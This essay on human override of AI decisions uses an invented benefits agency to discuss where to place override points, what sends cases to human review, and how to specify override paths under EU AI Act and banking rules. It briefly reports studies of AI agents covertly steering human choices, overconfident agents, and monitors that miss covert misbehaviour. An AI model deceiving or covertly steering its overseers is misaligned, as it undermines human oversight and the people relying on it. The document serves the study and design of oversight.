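# Human override of AI decisions: where it is placed, how it is specified, and how well it works

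## What a human override is and which parts it needs

In a human override, a person stops, changes or reverses what an AI system has decided or is about to do. Regulators and developers present it as a safeguard against machine error in medicine, lending, policing and welfare.

In an invented example, a benefits agency uses an AI system to compare claimants' files with wage records and recommend suspending payments to people who seem to earn too much. Each recommendation goes onto a list, and a batch program carries out all the suspensions on it at 02:00 every night. One afternoon the system flags a claimant whose employer reported the same month's wages twice. A caseworker sees the double entry and overrides the recommendation by taking the claimant off the list, so the next payment goes out as usual.

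The recommendation has no effect until it joins the list, after which the suspension will happen unless somebody steps in. Joining the list is therefore a *decision point*, a step at which the system's output determines what happens next to a person, an asset or another system. The *commitment point* is the moment after which nobody can undo the action without unacceptable harm or expense. For a claimant who pays the rent out of each payment, it is 02:00, because the agency can send the arrears later but cannot undo a missed rent day. A claimant with savings has longer. The *override path* is everything between the signal that something is wrong and the changed outcome: the wage record on the screen, the caseworker, the caseworker's authority to remove a case, the button that removes it, and the button's effect on the batch.

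Sources differ on whether an override must happen before the AI's output takes effect. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), focuses on the period before then, when a person can still prevent the harm. CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher*, a software design pattern from Australia's national science agency, also includes a fallback that returns the system to its state before the AI's decision. The wider usage suits the benefits agency better, because a caseworker who restores a payment at 09:00 has still reversed the system's action, even if a rent payment has already bounced.

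### Acts that people confuse with an override

The term "override" is often used too broadly. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a design for governing robots while they run, lists five powers under the heading "Human Override Interface": approving every action beforehand, approving only the risky ones, interrupting, taking direct control, and inspecting afterwards what happened. Inspection changes nothing by itself and approving an action lets it proceed, so neither is an override.

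Approval in advance and veto both let a person look at a case before 02:00, but they differ in what happens if that person does nothing. With approval in advance, the agency would require a caseworker's signature before any suspension could join the list. A caseworker who signed would override nothing; only a refusal would stop the system's output. With a veto, suspensions would go ahead unless a caseworker objected by 18:00. Using the veto would be a narrow kind of override, because it could block a suspension but could not change it to a smaller deduction or restore a payment that stopped the night before.

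Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the approval requirement to a gate, because the process cannot finish without approval, and the veto to a switch, because the process runs to its end unless someone uses it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) put the two on neighbouring levels of their automation scale, five and six, which Baum and Laux think overlooks a difference in kind. For example, if the caseworker is off sick, nobody loses a payment that night when approval is required in advance, whereas everybody on the list does when the caseworker only has a veto.

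An emergency stop halts the system without deciding any individual case. An IT manager who cancels tonight's whole batch after a faulty data import protects the claimants the system flagged wrongly, but payments also continue to those it flagged correctly. The EU's AI Act treats overriding and stopping separately. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page covers the power to disregard, override or reverse an output in one point, and a stop button that brings the system to a safe halt in the next. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scoring scheme for national policies, also gives its top mark only to policies that define both mechanisms.

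Escalation passes the decision to someone with more authority while the action waits. A caseworker who cannot tell whether the second wage entry is a mistake sends the file to a team leader, and the claimant's position stays the same until the team leader rules. The claimant has to come off the list in the meantime, because otherwise the batch run will carry out the action before the team leader rules.

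An appeal starts with the person affected. For example, a benefits claimant finds their account empty, calls the agency and asks for a review. Whoever then restores the payment performs the override. The EDPS recommends clear appeal mechanisms partly because affected people see faults that developers and auditors miss. If no caseworker noticed the error, the claimant's call may be the first sign of it, but the call comes after the commitment point.

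### In, on and over the loop

Much guidance describes human involvement as being in, on or over the loop. A human in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and steps in on exceptions. A human over the loop sets the system's objectives and reviews its overall results.

These definitions come from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) and are not universal. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, treats over the loop and on the loop as the same role, a supervisor who can take control when something unexpected happens. An agency that reports having a human over the loop may therefore mean a caseworker who can intervene in time to save a claimant's payment, or a director who reads error rates once a quarter.

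The term "human in the loop" also has several origins. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where the person's responses help train the model. Someone who corrects the agency's old cases to improve next year's model is in the loop in the machine-learning sense, but has no power to keep anyone's payment running.

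The main weakness of the labels is that they describe a person's place in the process but not what the person can achieve, and agreeing on their meanings would not fix this. A caseworker who must click "approve" four hundred times in a shift is in the loop. Baum and Laux point out that such a person can be a necessary part of every decision and still provide no oversight, while a well-prepared monitor outside the chain may protect people better. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports a trial in which AI agents had covert instructions to favour one option, and the human participants chose that option 86% of the time. The figure alone does not show how many would have chosen it anyway, but it is reason enough to doubt that a person's sign-off proves that the person made the decision.

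The labels are also vague about time. The agency could describe both a caseworker who goes through the list at 17:00 and an auditor who reads the log the next morning as on the loop. Only the caseworker can still prevent a suspension, even though the system produced the list hours earlier. Baum and Laux focus on whether a person can intervene before an output takes effect, however long the output has been waiting.

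### From supervisory control to an impossible task

The human in the loop was originally an engineering concept. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control undersea vehicles from a distance, including through supervisory control of semiautonomous systems. In supervisory control, a machine controls itself from moment to moment while a person instructs it, watches it and intervenes when necessary.

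Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, identify a diagram in Sheridan's work as possibly one of the earliest drawings of such a loop. In it, sensors report to a controller, which decides what to do and sends instructions back to the motors, and a wider circuit runs through the human operator. The paper argues that decision systems have no such return path. At the benefits agency, the wage record comes from an employer and the suspension affects a claimant. The caseworker doesn't learn the result unless the agency builds a channel for reporting it. Wilson and colleagues would drop the loop metaphor and ask what people can see, when they can intervene and whether the intervention has any effect.

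In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why giving a person a place in the circuit is not enough. Bainbridge observed that designers of process plants and flight decks automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who mainly watches the automatic system and, when it fails, either takes over or calls someone more experienced. Vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody must notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

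Bainbridge's deeper objection is that the operator cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them. The plant's owners installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." This applies most strongly when the person has the same data as the machine and must work at its speed. The caseworker is in a better position, with until 02:00 to act and the option to phone the employer, who may know something that no wage record contains.

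### The five links of an override path

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, break the overseer's work into a cycle of four steps: monitoring the system, assessing the risk, deciding what to do and intervening. In their hospital example, a radiologist detects a false result in an AI tool's reading of a head scan, judges it a danger to the patient, decides to override it and changes the report. The intervention changes the situation, and the overseer returns to monitoring. Gaube and colleagues present this loop as something to build, whereas Wilson and colleagues find no loop in decision systems. They say the steps require relevant information that people can detect and interpret, overseers with the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a feasible intervention.

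A human override corrects a wrong suspension only if five steps happen in order: the case reaches a person, the person notices the error, the person decides to act, the person acts in time, and the system carries out the decision. The chance of correcting the error is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier ones happened.

**The case reaches a person.** This may not happen when there are too many cases to review. If the agency's staff check a random one in twenty suspensions, no one reviews about nineteen in twenty of the wrong ones. EDPS warns that people outside such a sample may be harmed by errors and have no immediate way to seek redress, and that this risk is greater when the system performs worse for particular groups.

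**The person notices the error.** A person can miss evidence that is in view. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road, was watching a television show on a phone. EDPS reports that US investigators also faulted Uber's design for doing too little to keep the driver attentive. A subtler failure is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. A caseworker with this bias reads the doubled wage entry as confirmation that the claimant earns too much.

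**The person decides to act.** Employers can discourage staff from overriding an algorithm's decision. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade it because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax data against welfare claims, performance targets rewarded issuing more debt notices, and many employees passed notices on without proper review. EDPS does not say how many corrections this pressure prevented.

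**The person acts in time.** At the agency, a signature rule could prevent this. If the caseworker finds the double entry at 17:30 and needs the team leader's consent to remove a claimant, nothing can be done until the team leader returns at 08:00. Machines can leave far less time. Bainbridge noted that an operator who must act quickly has to act on minimal information. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, and advised against building the process if nobody could provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

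**The system carries out the override.** Suppose the batch program copies the list at 20:00 and works from that copy. The caseworker removes the claimant at 21:00, the screen confirms the removal, and at 02:00 the suspension goes through anyway. In systems built on language models, an instruction given once may have less effect as the model continues planning. *Structured Authority Injection* (2026) describes a remedy for teams of robots, in which the software stores each operator override and places it at the start of every later planning prompt. A failure at this last step is also unfair to the operator. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, and the caseworker whose removal never reached the batch program is in that position.

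### Giving the path a name

All five links may hold at the agency only because one experienced caseworker knows whom to call. A *named override path* is an override path with its own name and a written specification of its owner, trigger, scope, effect, time limit, default and record, so that it still works when that caseworker is away.

"Human override" has no standard definition, and engineers have built similar mechanisms under other names. *Structured Authority Injection* sorts operators' corrections into constraints, priorities and strategies, with fixed rules for which prevails when they conflict. The override interface in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* explains to the operator why a case came up and records every intervention. CSIRO offers a switch that turns off the AI component and a channel for complaints. Each design covers some of what a named override path needs in writing.

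## Where to place override points

Before the benefits agency writes down an override path, it has to decide which of its system's actions need one and when a caseworker should step in. It can do this in five steps.

1. List the system's actions by class, grouping those with the same kind of effect. Suppose the agency's system also sends letters asking for payslips, refers files to fraud investigators and closes claims. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that calling a whole system "autonomous" hides such differences, because the word covers powers as unlike as restarting a service and deleting a branch of code.
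2. Find the commitment point of each class. For a suspension it is 02:00, and for a fraud referral it is the moment an investigator starts questioning the claimant's employer. A checkpoint after that moment can only document the damage.
3. Rate how severe a mistake would be and how far anyone could reverse it. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore regulator, contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can easily move, with one that emails people outside the organisation. The agency should rate each class by the people a mistake would hurt most, such as claimants without savings.
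4. Ask whether a person could detect the error at that point. A caseworker with the wage record, a phone and an afternoon probably could. One who sees a name and a risk score at 01:55 could not, and the agency would have to move the check earlier or supply better evidence.
5. Choose a place before, during or after the action. Approval beforehand suits actions that are harmful and hard to undo. A halt during the action suits long runs in which trouble shows before the end, and review afterwards suits actions that someone can cheaply reverse.

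For the invented agency, the result might look like this:

| Action | Commitment point | Harm if wrong | Could a person detect the error? | Override point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter asking for payslips | Posting | Low; a second letter corrects it | Yes, from the claimant's reply | After |
| Suspension of one payment | 02:00 | High for a claimant without savings | Yes, with the wage record and a call to the employer | Before, for selected cases |
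| A whole night's batch | From 02:00, case by case | High, for hundreds of people | Yes, from an unusual total | During |
| Referral to fraud investigators | First contact with the employer | High; the employer cannot forget the question | Yes, with the full file | Before, for every case |
| Closure of a claim | End of the period for contesting it | High; the claimant must apply again | Yes, with the full file | Before, for every case |

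Dayos used a similar procedure for its own IT support, according to IMDA. It scored every type of support ticket on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The AI agent handles password resets and other reversible requests, which make up 60% of tickets, and a cross-section of these is audited every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. IMDA reports the saving in licence fees but no error rates, so its account shows that a company can run the procedure but not whether the tiers are in the right place.

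### What sends a case to a person

Single suspensions are the decisions in the table for which it is hardest to place an override point. The system recommends 10,000 a month, too many for caseworkers to study closely, so there has to be a way to select the cases they see.

One option is to place the override point where the model's confidence is low. Many models attach a confidence score to each output, and the agency could send a caseworker every recommendation that scores below 0.8. The rest would go through without review, including cases where the model is confident but wrong. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) gives figures for a model working on hospital records. At a threshold of 0.8, 3% of cases passed automatically, and the model was right in 93% of them. Out of 10,000 cases, that means 300 automatic decisions and about 21 unreviewed errors. A threshold of 0.95 raised accuracy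 to 98.6%, but only about 90 of every 10,000 cases passed, and people had to handle the rest.

The usefulness of a confidence trigger therefore depends on how many errors fall below its threshold. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, counts each model's errors at a confidence of 0.9 or more, because a gate can escalate only the errors below its threshold. At the benefits agency, the double wage entry makes the claimant's income look twice as high as it is. This puts the apparent income further above the limit and could make the system more confident that the payment should stop, in which case a confidence trigger would miss the error that the caseworker caught.

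Agents built on language models often misjudge their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), after finishing a task, agents using Google's Gemini estimated their chance of success at 77%, when the true rate was 22%. Telling agents to look for bugs in the result tended to improve their estimates, though they were still too high. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that some models overestimate their accuracy and others underestimate it, and that this varies by subject, so one fixed adjustment could not correct the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models that reason at length before answering were no better at predicting their own success.

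Training can make an agent's stated confidence more accurate. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded an agent for confidence that matched the eventual outcome of a multi-step task. In a simulated household environment, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. This confidence score is a better guide for ranking cases, but some confident errors will remain.

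A second model is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pair of models that matched merchants to database records and sent 367 doubtful cases to a review queue. In 46 other cases, both models wrongly reported that no match existed. Those results were accepted, so a reviewer who looked only at disagreements would miss them.

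Some designs let the agent decide when to escalate. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes an agent that consults a set of rules before each consequential action and then proceeds, corrects itself or asks a person. The paper acknowledges that the same check can give different results from one run to the next. EDPS adds that a system may continue despite registering high uncertainty, unless its designers built a way to hand over to a person.

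A rule based on the type of action avoids this problem because it does not rely on the model's self-assessment. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computations, an agent must ask before it submits a workflow, even if the user has switched off confirmations for routine commands. But such rules are crude. Requiring a caseworker for every suspension puts all 10,000 cases back in the queue, and people who get too many prompts start approving them by reflex. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by reversibility and impact, but warns that coarse classes stop safe actions and very fine ones are hard to maintain.

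Irreversibility alone can trigger a human override point, but this fails when someone mislabels the action. An agency might label payment suspensions reversible because a clerk can restore the payment, even though a tenant who missed rent as a result cannot undo that. A trigger that included housing costs and savings would work better than one based only on the type of transaction.

Anomaly triggers respond to unusual behaviour, such as IMDA's example of an agent that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. These triggers can catch problems that nobody wrote a rule for, but they miss errors that look normal. If a payroll company's software update doubles the wages of thousands of people, a trigger can miss the error because doubled wages are no longer unusual. False alarms also increase in proportion to the number of actions monitored. Jarmak calculates that a monitor that wrongly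 flags 1% of harmless actions will raise 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless actions.

Random sampling selects cases regardless of the system's confidence, so it can reach any kind of error, including high-confidence ones. A small sample protects few people, so it is mainly useful for finding errors that the other triggers miss. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests auditing a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%, including both positive and negative outcomes.

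### Spending a fixed amount of review time

Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 recommended suspensions are wrong, and that the agency's caseworkers have 20,000 minutes a month for review. They could spend two minutes on every case. If they notice 15% of the errors at that speed, they stop 75 wrong suspensions. Or the agency could use its triggers to select 2,000 cases, which contain 350 of the errors, and have caseworkers spend ten minutes on each. If they notice 60% of those errors, they stop 210 wrong suspensions.

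| | Review everything | Review a selection |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Minutes per case | 2 | 10 |
| Total minutes | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Errors among the reviewed cases | 500 | 350 |
| Share of those errors noticed | 15% | 60% |
| Wrong suspensions stopped | 75 | 210 |
| Wrong suspensions that go ahead | 425 | 290 |

The result assumes that the triggers select cases well and that longer review finds many more errors. If the 2,000 cases were chosen at random, they would contain about 100 errors, and caseworkers would stop 60 of them, fewer than the 75 they would stop by skimming every case. At that rate, selective review stops more errors than skimming only if the 2,000 cases contain more than 125 errors, a quarter of the total. If the selected cases contain 350 errors, caseworkers must notice more than 21% of them to do better than skimming. Ten minutes spent rereading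 the same wage record might not achieve that, but ten minutes that include a call to the employer might.

The calculation also counts every error as equally harmful and leaves out correct suspensions that caseworkers cancel by mistake. They could make that mistake in 9,500 cases under full review and 1,650 under selective review.

Some evidence suggests that selecting cases for human review can work. Jarmak cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues (2025) on catching AI agents that misbehave covertly. Sending people only the flagged cases raised detection by about 15% over blanket oversight, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 cases perfectly, then tires and loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system sent this reviewer all 125 proposed actions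 of a coding agent, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% did. Turan did not test real reviewers, and selection helped because the simulated reviewer was assumed to tire, so the result supports the agency's reasoning but none of its numbers.

Whether a case is worth reviewing at all depends on what an error costs. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a simple rule. Let *q* be the chance that the output is right, *L* the loss from an error, *c* the cost of a review and *r* the chance that an error remains after it. Accepting the output costs (1 − *q*)*L* on average, and reviewing it costs *c* + *rL*. Review is cheaper when

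*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*.

In the agency's selected group, 17.5% of cases are wrong before review and 7% afterwards, so *q* is 0.825 and *r* is 0.07. If ten minutes of a caseworker's time cost €6, review is worth its cost when a wrong suspension does more than about €57 of harm. Among the other 8,000 cases, only 1.9% are wrong, and the threshold rises to about €533. A missed rent payment could easily cost a claimant more than that. By this rule, the agency should spend ten minutes on each of the 10,000 cases, which would take five times the staff. The limit of 20,000 minutes is a budget decision, and claimants whose wrong suspensions go uncorrected bear its cost.

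The selection leaves out 150 errors. No caseworker sees them, and at 02:00 all 150 claimants lose a payment. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues for judging a review budget by the wrong answers it leaves below the cutoff, and by that standard the 150 errors missed are as important as the 210 caught. But the agency would not know about the 150 unless it checked some unselected cases. Suppose it moved 200 of its 2,000 review slots to a random sample of the other 8,000 cases. The sample would contain about four errors, of which caseworkers would catch two. The 200 cases that lost their slots might have contained 35 errors, of which caseworkers would have caught 21. So the agency might stop 19 fewer wrong suspensions a month to get an estimate of what its triggers miss.

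That estimate is useful because the 150 may not be a random mixture. Most could be people with two part-time jobs whose records the system misreads with high confidence. Jarmak recommends deliberately sampling the kinds of case in which a monitor is likely to fail, then reweighting the results to match the real mix of cases. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) goes further with an algorithm that uses each round of checks to find where the AI is unreliable and directs the next round there. For people already affected, the remedy has to come after the action, through an appeal that restores the payment quickly.

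### Single actions and whole plans

Each review so far has concerned one suspension. When an AI agent carries out a task in many steps, designers also have to decide whether a person should approve each step or the plan as a whole.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed systems that pause for approval while they run and found that most of the 15 in commercial use ask about single commands or calls. The person sees exactly what is about to happen but has to answer many questions during a long task. Bundling related actions into one request reduces the number of questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests, for example, presenting five file changes together.

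A deeper problem with approving steps one at a time is that harmless steps can add up to something nobody authorised. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, points out that ordinary access controls check each request separately. Suppose the benefits agency's agent is allowed to read medical notes to explain a gap in a claimant's earnings, and is also allowed to write to employers. If it does both in turn, it could disclose the claimant's illness to their boss. A caseworker who approves the two steps an hour apart may not notice this risk, but would have a better chance of seeing it if both steps were on one page.

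A person reviewing a plan can also edit it, as well as accept or refuse it. IMDA suggests that people edit complex plans before the agent starts. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) studied 35 developers of AI agents. Seven had added steps at which users confirm, approve or revise what the agent does, and one of them let users modify the agent's plan for a customer-support case.

A plan is written before all the facts are known, though. If the employer replies that the claimant left in March, the rest of the plan may no longer make sense, and the earlier approval doesn't cover what the agent should do now. The agency would do best to approve the plan once, require new approval if the agent departs from it, and keep a separate check on any step that cannot be undone.

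### Widening autonomy one class at a time

The first placement need not be final. If caseworkers find almost nothing wrong with the letters asking for payslips, they could spend that review time on suspensions instead. Jarmak proposes widening a system's autonomy one step at a time and separately for each class of action, because a good record in one class is weak evidence about another. Hundreds of successful service restarts do not show that an agent can safely replace passwords, and hundreds of good letters would not show that the agency's system can close claims.

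Under Jarmak's procedure, an organisation first defines the class, what counts as a correct outcome, and how large a rise in failures would rule out more autonomy. It then records every proposal, including those that people rejected or left unanswered, and calculates the uncertainty in the resulting rates. It also tests whether reviewers understand what the action will affect and how to undo it. The organisation moves the class up one step only if all of this supports the change.

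Approval rates alone can mislead. Suppose caseworkers approve all 200 letters that the system drafts, but first correct the month in 60 of them. The approval rate is 100%, yet without the caseworkers 60 claimants would have received a letter about the wrong month. The share approved *without changes*, 70%, is more informative. Even that share may be high because reviewers are hurried, so Jarmak also tracks what happened after each action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests considering automatic approval for any type of action that users always approve. That is reasonable for harmless actions, but for others there is a risk that users approve out of habit and not because the system works well.

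The amount of evidence matters too. Jarmak mentions a practitioner's proposal to widen autonomy once people approve about 95% of actions unchanged, but notes that no measurement supports the figure. A system that fails once in a hundred cases still has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without a failure. If failures are rare but disastrous, an organisation may never collect enough cases to justify letting the system act alone.

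For this reason Jarmak always requires human approval for irreversible actions with wide effects, however good the record. At the agency, this rule would cover claim closures and fraud referrals. Not everyone treats such limits as permanent. Dayos plans to reconsider some of the tasks it now keeps from its agent as safeguards improve. In *PegasusAI Studio*, confirmation is only a default, because users can switch on an "autopilot" setting in which the agent acts without it.

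### Control by design or control in operation

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that the most important control comes when people design the system, before it has made any errors to catch. Santoro's example is a report that links an unspecified white van to a threat. Soldiers would judge each van by its movements, timing and distance from known dangers. If those cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, Santoro argues, engineers can build them into the model, which will apply them more consistently than someone tired and under fire. How many missed threats to accept for fewer civilian deaths is a policy question to settle before the system is used in the field.

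In *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, Santoro extends the argument to public services. If a police dispatch system sends too many patrols to minority neighbourhoods, overriding individual dispatches does not fix the cause, which lies in the training data and in how the designers defined risk. The EDPS checklist partly supports this view. It states that oversight cannot make up for a bad design, and that a system that needs frequent intervention should not go into production until its operators have fixed the underlying problem. On that view, an agency with 500 wrong suspensions a month should start by changing its system to recognise duplicate wage entries.

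The usual reply is that designers cannot foresee everything. EDPS gives the example of a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. Santoro answers that novel situations are hard for people too, and asks why one person under extreme pressure should do better than a model with extensive data. A separate difficulty is that any rule that blocks actions above a certain risk has to trade false alarms against rare catastrophes, and Duffey (2026) maintains in *Admissibility Alignment* that nobody can fully settle that trade-off in advance.

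Santoro's answer, like Bainbridge's objection to human monitors, is strongest when the person has seconds to act and knows no more than the system. The caseworker is not in that position. The caseworker also doesn't need to solve a strange case on the spot, because taking the claimant off the list gives them time to find out more, whereas a soldier who waits may be killed. The double wage entry also shows how the two kinds of control depend on each other, since engineers can write a rule against duplicates only after somebody has noticed one.

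Santoro still has people watch the system while it runs for signs that it is failing as a whole, and step in when it is. At the agency, that person would watch the nightly total of recommended suspensions, which is normally about 330. If it rises to 3,000 after a payroll company's update, someone should hold the entire batch before anyone reads the files.

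## What a named override path specifies, and what the law requires

Suppose a caseworker notices at 01:20 that 3,000 suspensions are waiting. The caseworker has forty minutes to find out who may hold the batch, how to reach that person, and whether a hold would stop every suspension. A written specification answers these questions in advance. The table gives a specification for each of three override paths at the benefits agency. A caseworker uses Case Hold to protect one claimant, a duty manager uses Batch Stop to halt a night's suspensions, and a review officer uses Payment Restore to reverse a suspension after it has happened.

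| Name | Case Hold | Batch Stop | Payment Restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner and deputy | The caseworker on the file; the late-shift caseworker | The duty manager; the on-call IT manager | The review officer; the head of reviews |
| Trigger | Evidence that the wage record is wrong or out of date, or any other serious doubt | More than 660 suspensions in one night, or a known fault in the data | A claimant's appeal, or an error that staff find after 02:00 |
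| Scope of authority | One claimant's suspension; no power to close a claim | All of one night's suspensions; no power to pick out single cases | Any suspension from the past 90 days; no power to cancel a debt |
| Effect on the system | The batch program skips the claimant every night until the hold ends | The batch program starts no further suspensions | The payment system sends the missing money the same day |
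| Time limit | Use by 01:55; settle the case within 10 working days | Use before the last suspension; decide what to do with the batch by 18:00 | Decide within one working day of the appeal |
| Default if nobody answers | A selected case that nobody has opened stays out of that night's batch | The program holds the batch if neither owner nor deputy replies within 15 minutes | The agency restores the payment until somebody decides |
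| Reason codes | Duplicate wages; wrong person; old wages; other, with an explanation | Abnormal total; faulty import; software fault; other, with an explanation | Wrong data; wrong rule; new evidence; other, with an explanation |
| Record | Recommendation, caseworker, time, evidence, later outcome | Total, who stopped and released the batch, times, suspensions already made | Who decided, time, amount, days without money, cause |
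| Review date | Every three months | After every use, and every six months | Every three months |

No law prescribes these ten fields. Banking rules provide models for the owner, trigger, scope, reason codes and record, and the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a system have authority. The effect, time limit and default matter because the batch runs at 02:00 even if no one has answered the phone by then.

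The path's *name* prevents confusion when a caseworker phones IT. A caseworker who asks for "a stop" could mean one claimant's case, tonight's batch or the whole AI system. The name also lets the agency count how often staff use each path.

The *owner* should be one identifiable person on each shift. If the specification names "the operations team" instead, every member may assume a colleague is handling the call. The *deputy* covers illness and holidays, and needs a working password and the same permissions as the owner.

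A written *trigger* matters most in doubtful cases. Any duty manager would act on 3,000 suspensions, but 700 could be the start of a fault or just a busy night, and two managers might decide differently. Recital 73 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for mechanisms that help overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene". A number alone would miss a fault that affects only 50 people, so the trigger for Case Hold also includes any other serious doubt.

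People who don't know the *scope* of their authority may do too little for fear of exceeding it, or they may do too much. For example, a duty manager who removes individual claimants from the batch is making decisions about files that only the caseworkers have read.

The *effect* must match what the owner expects. Suppose a hold takes a claimant off only one night's list. The caseworker goes home believing the case will wait until the employer replies, but the system puts the claimant back on the list the next afternoon.

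Each path needs a *time limit* for using it and another for settling the matter afterwards. Without a cutoff for use, a caseworker may press the button at 01:59, after the program has already read the list. If holds never end, a claimant who earns too much keeps receiving money and may later owe the agency several months of payments.

The *default* exists even if nobody writes it down, because at 02:00 the batch program will either include an unopened case or leave it out. If the agency never chose the default, a programmer did, perhaps without considering whether claimants could pay their rent. The defaults in the table favour claimants and cost the agency money, because it may make a payment it never recovers each night that an unopened case stays out of the batch.

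*Reason codes* let an agency count overrides by reason. If 130 of a month's 210 holds carry the code for duplicate wages, the agency knows which fault to fix first. But hurried caseworkers may pick the first code on the list, and if the list lacks the true reason, many cases end up under "other".

The *record* should let someone who was not there reconstruct the decision. It should also include the later outcome, since without it nobody can tell whether the override was right. The *review date* keeps the rest of the specification current. The trigger of 660 is twice the normal nightly total, so if the agency's caseload doubles, the alarm will go off on ordinary nights and duty managers will learn to dismiss it.

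### Bank credit ratings

The most developed legal rules on overrides apply to banks. With a banking supervisor's permission, a bank may use its own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default. A model sorts borrowers into grades, which help determine how much capital the bank must hold against its loans. A loan officer who hears that a company has lost its main customer may override the model and lower the company's grade. An officer may also raise a grade, which lets the bank hold less capital, so lawmakers had good reason to regulate overrides.

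Article 172(3) of the European Union's Capital Requirements Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2013), requires banks to document when human judgement may override a rating and who approves the override. Banks must also document each override and the person responsible, then analyse how the overridden loans performed, with a separate assessment for each person. For example, if one officer raised the grades of forty companies, the bank must check how many of them defaulted.

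The Regulation covers overrides of a model's inputs as well as its outputs. At the benefits agency, deleting the duplicate wage entry would be an input override, and taking the claimant off the list would be an output override. A caseworker who only takes the claimant off the list protects this month's payment but leaves the error in the data, so the system may flag the same claimant next month.

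Under the European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on PD Estimation, LGD Estimation and Treatment Defaulted Exposures* (2017), banks should record the size of each override, the reason, the date, and who made and approved it. Where possible, staff should choose the reason from a fixed list. Each bank should set a maximum acceptable override rate for every model and act when overrides exceed it. If there are many overrides, the bank should improve the model.

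A maximum override rate helps reveal when staff decisions conflict with test results. If tests suggest that a model misgrades 5% of borrowers but staff change 20% of its grades, then either the tests missed something or staff are changing many correct grades. The limit could do harm if managers treated it as a quota, because an officer close to it might leave a wrong grade alone. The benefits agency would do better to treat exceeding its limit as a reason to investigate the system, and never refuse an individual hold because of the limit.

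The EBA wants banks to monitor these rates separately for each "calibration segment", a group of loans whose model estimates the bank adjusts together. An overall average can hide a problem in one group. Suppose the agency's caseworkers hold 210 of 10,000 recommended suspensions in a month, a rate of 2.1%. If 120 of those holds concern a group of 400 claimants with two part-time jobs, the rate in that group is 30%, and the system probably misreads their wages.

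Under the guidelines, banks should also limit how far staff can make a borrower look safer than the model predicts, but should not limit how far staff can make an estimate more cautious. An agency could copy this asymmetry by letting caseworkers put any suspension on hold on their own, while requiring a second signature to suspend someone the system did not flag. It would first have to decide which direction counts as cautious. For a claimant, that is continued payment, but an agency worried about its budget might choose stopping payment.

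Override records remain useful after a bank replaces its model. One bank asked whether it could ignore past overrides when calibrating a new model, arguing that staff had made them in response to weaknesses specific to the old one. EBA answered that calibration should generally take them into account, because an override may reflect information that the model lacks. If the old grades no longer fit the new scale, the bank should record a deficiency, adjust for it where possible and add a margin of caution to its estimates. The agency that placed holds for duplicate wages could likewise use last year's holds to test a replacement system before relying on it.

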